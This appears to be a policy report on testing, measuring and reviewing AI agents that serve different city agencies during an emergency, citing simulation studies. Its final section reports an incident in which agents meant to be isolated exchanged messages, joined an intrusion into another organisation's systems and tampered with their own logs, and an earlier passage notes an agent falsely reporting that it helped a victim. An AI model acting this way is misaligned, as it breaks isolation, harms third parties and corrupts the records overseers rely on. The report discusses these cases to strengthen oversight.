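*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. The fire service's and transit operator's agents may share an underlying model even if they come from different suppliers.

### A test plan in four stages

The agencies should agree before each stage on what results would stop them from going on to the next, because whoever paid for the system will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

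In a **tabletop exercise**, officials meet to talk through the substation fire while a facilitator gives them new facts at set times, such as that the phone network is down or that the person who decides about the feeder can't be reached. The officials read out what the written mandates and rules require each agent to do, so no software has to run. The exercise costs little and exposes gaps in the agreement, such as duties that no joint plan can satisfy or a word that two agencies read differently. The rollout should stop if the officials can't say who decides about the feeder, or if two agents' default actions are dangerous together.

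**Shared simulation.** Next, the agencies connect the agents they intend to use to a simulated city. Testers can repeat the evening thousands of times with different fires, cut the links, make one agent send false information, or flood the officials with requests. If *n* independent runs produce no serious failure, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1 percent for 300 runs. This bound applies only to the kinds of evening the simulator can produce. If an agent even once breaches a duty it may never trade away, the agencies should stop the rollout until they have found and fixed the cause. They should also stop if a simple fixed rule does as well as the agents.

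Once the agents have been tested in a simulator, they see live data and make recommendations, but staff still make every decision. This stage reveals problems that don't appear in a simulator's clean data, such as outdated maps and mislabeled sensors. Staff should record their own choice before they see the agent's recommendation. The rollout should stop if staff keep accepting bad recommendations, or if the agents ask more questions than staff can answer.

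Nobody carries out the recommendations automatically at this stage, so it shows little about how the agents would react to each other's actions. Citywide blackouts are also too rare to wait for, so the agencies should hold a joint exercise with real crews and vehicles. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a cross-border exercise in which a search team that used social media found 95.45 percent of the simulated casualties, while a team using only conventional methods found 86.36 percent. These percentages fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been only two people. Comparing two teams is a good design, but a city would need to repeat the exercise before relying on the result.

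In the final stage, limited live use, the agents act on their own, but only on decisions that officials can reverse, in one district and at quiet hours. They might decide which convoy uses a road, while a named person still makes any decision about the power feeder. This stage shows how drivers, the public and other companies' vehicles respond. Staff should sometimes disconnect an agent to check that the others can work without it. The rollout should stop if an agent exceeds its authority, even if no one is hurt, or if officials can't halt it within the agreed time. If a supplier replaces the underlying model, the agent should be tested in the simulator again.

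### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what the agencies need to know.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Excess harm | (harm with the arrangement − harm under the best joint plan) / harm under the best joint plan |
| Loss to one mandate | (the agency's harm with the arrangement − its harm acting alone) / its harm acting alone |
| Time to agreement | time when the agents settle a conflict − time when they detect it |
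| Share escalated | decisions the agents pass to a person / all decisions |
| False claims detected | false claims the agencies detect / all false claims |

After a simulated run, testers search through the possible plans with full knowledge of the facts to find the best joint plan. No real team would have had that knowledge, so some harm beyond what the best plan would have caused is normal. Measuring this excess also requires the common scale of harm that the agencies have to negotiate.

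"Acting alone" means each agent follows its own mandate without shared rules. The loss to a mandate is in the agency's own units, so it needs no common scale. A positive loss means the agency would be better off without the arrangement.

Testers have to keep unsettled conflicts in the record as timeouts, because leaving them out would make the average settlement time look better than it is. A low escalation rate can also be misleading, because the agents may be making decisions they should have passed to a person. Testers should list beforehand which decisions need a person and count how many of those the agents fail to escalate. They also have to plant false claims themselves, because in a real emergency nobody knows how many claims are false.

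The scorecard below is illustrative. Its figures are invented, for one simulated evening in the substation city.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess harm | (460 − 400) / 400 | 15% | 20% | Yes |
| Fire service: minutes until the fire is under control | (72 − 90) / 90 | −20% | 0% | Yes |
| Police: minutes that emergency routes are blocked | (45 − 50) / 50 | −10% | 0% | Yes |
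| Transit: average minutes a passenger waits | (46 − 40) / 40 | +15% | 0% | No |
| Utility: average hours a customer has no power | (4.5 − 5) / 5 | −10% | 0% | Yes |
| Median time to agreement | Middle value of 40 disputes | 9 seconds | 20 seconds | Yes |
| Time to agreement on the feeder | 6:39:20 − 6:35:10 | 250 seconds | 60 seconds | No |
| Share escalated | 30 / 600 | 5% | 10% | Yes |
| False claims detected | 14 / 20 | 70% | 60% | Yes |

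Transit does worse under this arrangement than it would alone, so it has a reason to leave, and its agent has a reason to dispute every power cut. The agencies would miss this and approve the arrangement if they looked only at total harm. The slow feeder dispute doesn't show in the median settlement time because most disputes are about roads. The agents took 250 seconds to settle it, ten seconds longer than a train four minutes away would have taken to reach the platform. The agencies should fix both problems before moving to the next stage.

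The last row also gives them the detection rate they need to set penalties for false claims.

### What current simulations show

Researchers have built several simulations of AI agents working together in emergencies. In *CREW-Wildfire*, Hyun, Waytowich and Chen (2025) put firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters on randomly generated maps. They tested four published methods of organizing AI agents, all using the model GPT-4o, in 410 runs across 16 configurations.

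The agents handled simple jobs well. With the best method, they cut all 18 marked trees in one small task and delivered all six firefighters to their target in another. But with every method, they failed to rescue anyone when they had to find the civilians first. In the firefighting tasks, a team lost 1 point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each agent lost.

| Average points lost | Four AI methods | Doing nothing |
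|---|---|---|
| Put out a fire with water | 593 to 636 | 520 |
| Contain a fire without water | 737 to 757 | 661 |

All four methods scored worse than leaving the fire alone, partly because agents kept following an old plan after the fire had crossed their line, and the fire then destroyed the agents. Scores varied more between runs than they differed from the score for doing nothing, but every method did worse in both tasks. A city's own tests should include doing nothing as a baseline.

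GPT-4o is far behind current models. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, by having them control robots in a burning home where the fire keeps spreading while the model computes its next action. Here more agents did help. When the task was to put out fires with full information, teams of four robots saved 17 to 30 percentage points more of the property's value than a single robot did.

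In the hardest task, the robots had to fight fires and rescue civilians using only camera images. Three human teams saved an average of 42 percent of the property's value, and the best model saved 32 percent. GPT-6.1 Terra brought 67 percent of civilians to safety, compared with 58 percent for the human teams, but it protected less of the civilians' health. The comparison with people is rough because there were only three human teams.

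Two of the findings matter for a city's test plan. GPT-6.1 Terra beat GPT-6 Luna by 9 points when each model controlled one robot, but Luna scored slightly higher when each controlled four, so a ranking of single agents may not hold for teams. Letting the robots broadcast messages also made them worse at protecting civilians' health in three of four comparisons. Agencies should run their simulation with and without each type of message to check whether that type helps.

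A simple rule can also beat language models. In *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (Silva and Macharet, 2025), agents that knew a building's layout carried water, food and medicine to victims inside it. A simple program sent each agent to the victim it could help most, unless a closer agent could fully help that victim. The program rescued 34 victims, while the best of eight language models averaged 28.5 and the worst 20. Some language-model agents ended the mission early, and one wrongly reported having helped a victim. The models did reach urgent victims in fewer steps than the program, which used urgency only to break ties. These were small models from 2025, and current ones may well beat the program, but a city should still check that its agents do better than the simple rule it would otherwise use.

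Agents can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages about a conflict, which would help when communication links fail. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six robots on a grid where each had to reach a different goal. The robots first exchanged rankings of the goals. When several wanted the same goal, each independently named the robot that should have it. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the program chose at random.

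Seven models produced 8,511 conflicts in 3,500 trials. Five agreed on the first attempt more than 90 percent of the time. The best, Gemma 4 12B, agreed 99 percent of the time, and the weakest 61 percent. For every model, the robots finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that favored the lowest-numbered robot, and the number of failed trials fell from 37 to 9.

The robots in each trial used identical copies of one model, saw the same map and knew that the others were copies. City agencies would probably have different models and maps, and they wouldn't share a score. In an example from the study, robot 1 is 3 steps from the disputed goal and 5 from the alternative, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the disputed goal and 8 from the alternative. The team's score depends on when the last robot arrives, so both name robot 2 for the disputed goal, and the team finishes in 5 steps instead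 of 8. If each robot cared only about its own trip, each would name itself.

The agents in all four simulations share one goal. These studies therefore test miscoordination, but not conflict of mandates.

### Tests with separate principals

No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to test agents that serve different principals in an emergency response. This gap is serious because results from agents that share a goal may not carry over. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can make the group's results worse. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) found that negotiations get harder when the parties' interests partly conflict and when their goals are all-or-nothing. Both conditions are present in the dispute over the feeder.

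The closest match is an electricity shortage that Andric (2026) simulates in *Diversity Without Fidelity*. Agents representing a grid authority, manufacturers, data center and telecom operators, utilities and a coalition of essential services negotiate whose power to cut first. Each agent has a private list of objectives and limits. They have 15 turns, after which the authority decides whatever they haven't settled.

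In 105 runs of this scenario without structured notes, including 45 with the models' reasoning mode on, the agents never reached agreement. When each agent kept short notes on its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its opponents and the open issues, they agreed in 53 of 60 runs. In another of the study's scenarios, giving agents a ready-made summary of the concessions didn't help.

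Andric designed the experiment to test whether models imitate human negotiators realistically, not whether they should manage a power grid. It doesn't measure how good the agreements were, and the only consequence for agents that held out was that the authority made the decision. Still, agencies should test their agents with the same memory and notes they will have in use, since such a small change made so much difference.

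*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) covers part of the problem with 200 negotiations in which agents have conflicting preferences and private information. Even when told explicitly what to keep secret, agents using GPT-5 revealed or hinted at 25 percent of the private items, and agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed or hinted at 51 percent. Testers in the substation city could give the police agent the location of a radio site and check whether the other agents can work it out.

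*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent stays within its principal's mandate, but its scenarios involve personal bargaining. *DiscernBench* (2026) covers whether a request exceeds an institution's authority, but its institutions share a goal. In the battery experiment by Poudel and colleagues, the goals conflicted, but there was no emergency.

A city with its own simulator can fill some of this gap by running each evening twice, once with every agent trying to minimize the city's total harm and once with each agent following its own mandate. Suppose, as in the scorecard, that the best joint plan causes 400 points of harm, the agents with a shared goal cause 420, and the agents with separate mandates cause 460. Roughly 20 points then come from miscoordination and 40 from the conflict of mandates. Better messages might remove much of the harm from miscoordination, but the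 agencies would need better rules to reduce the harm from conflicting mandates.

### Making a simulation useful to emergency planners

Planners may reasonably distrust a simulator they didn't help build. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency preparedness team for about 16 months. They simulated an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, eventually with 13,000 agents representing people in the crowd. The planners had not routinely used simulations before and made no promise to act on the results, but by the end the simulations had influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans.

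The researchers drew three lessons. The work should start with a scenario that planners can check against reality. Planners should see early versions, even flawed ones, because correcting the flaws brings out knowledge that nobody has written down. The simulation and the plans should change together as each reveals problems in the other.

The substation city could begin by simulating a past outage or fireworks night for which it has good records. If the simulated traffic jams and response times don't resemble the real ones, the city would have little reason to trust the simulator's predictions for a future blackout. The design study involved one team at one university and simulated a crowd instead of several agencies' agents, so its lessons are more sensible advice than tested findings.

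*WhatIf* (2026) describes a similar evacuation simulator that planners can change while it runs. It simulates more than 12,000 people, using ordinary software for their movement and a language model only when a person's circumstances change. A city could borrow this design to keep thousands of runs affordable.

### Reviewing a real event

After an emergency, each agency will have its own records and its own reasons to emphasize some of them. Simon, a Microsoft Security researcher who previously studied disaster communication, examines two incidents from 2026 that show how hard a review can be. In the larger one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into another organization's systems.

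Outside investigators produced the fullest account, but they worked on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact information and influenced the report's emphasis. The most detailed records remain sealed. OpenAI acknowledged that no agreed standard governs the disclosure of such incidents and later proposed its own. Simon argues that the organizations involved should agree on a standard, as emergency services have done for communication in disasters. The agreement would define a reportable incident, require the organizations to preserve evidence, set terms for independent access and name an authority to coordinate the review.

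Agencies need a common definition of a reportable incident, or they will count different things. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo counted long stops and the city counted reports of trouble, so their totals can't be compared. In the substation city, a reportable incident could be any breach of a duty that an agent may not trade, any action beyond an agent's authority, any case where an agent delays an emergency vehicle by more than two minutes, or any default action that starts because the links failed. The definition should include cases in which nobody was hurt, because a similar incident may hurt someone next time.

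Each entry in the agencies' shared log should give the request, the action, the time, the agent's software version, the rule it applied and the information it had. It should also identify who made each decision, as Qian and colleagues recommend. The agencies' clocks must match, and the agents must not be able to edit the log. In the larger OpenAI incident, at least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their own records, and investigators found successful changes in about 7 percent of the records they examined.

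As soon as someone reports an incident, each agency should save its logs, its agents' instructions and settings, and a working copy of the software. Reviewers can then replay the incident in the simulator even if the supplier has since replaced the model. The agreement should also name the people who may read every agency's records, set a deadline for access, and limit what an agency may withhold. Reviewers may need AI to search a large log, as the investigators of the OpenAI incident did. They should check samples by hand and preferably use a different model from the one under review, because a similar model might overlook the same errors.

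Simon separates three questions that reviewers could easily confuse: whether the agents coordinated well, whether their beliefs were true, and whether they had authority for what they did. In the larger incident, many agents organized their work around a false belief about how an automated scorer would judge it. Some used digital signatures to check who had sent a message, but a signature can't show that the message is true.

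Suppose the substation agents cut the feeder on time and within their authority, but passengers were still walking through the tunnel. The agents coordinated properly but wrongly believed the tunnel was empty, because transit's message covered only trains. The reviewers therefore propose requiring staff to check for people on foot before any "tunnel clear" message is sent.

After each major event, the university planners in the design study write an *after-action report* on what worked, what failed and what to improve. The substation agencies could do the same and give each proposed change an owner and a deadline. Before they adopt the new tunnel rule, they should replay the incident with it and rerun all their earlier test evenings, because waiting for the staff check might delay the power cut and endanger the fire crews. If the results are acceptable, the principals approve the change,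 and the incident becomes a permanent test for every later version of the agents.

California's SB 1246 takes effect about two and a half years after the December 2025 blackout. City agencies can change their own agreement much faster. They could adopt a temporary rule within days of an incident, such as sending every "tunnel clear" message to a person, and let it expire once the permanent rule has passed its tests.
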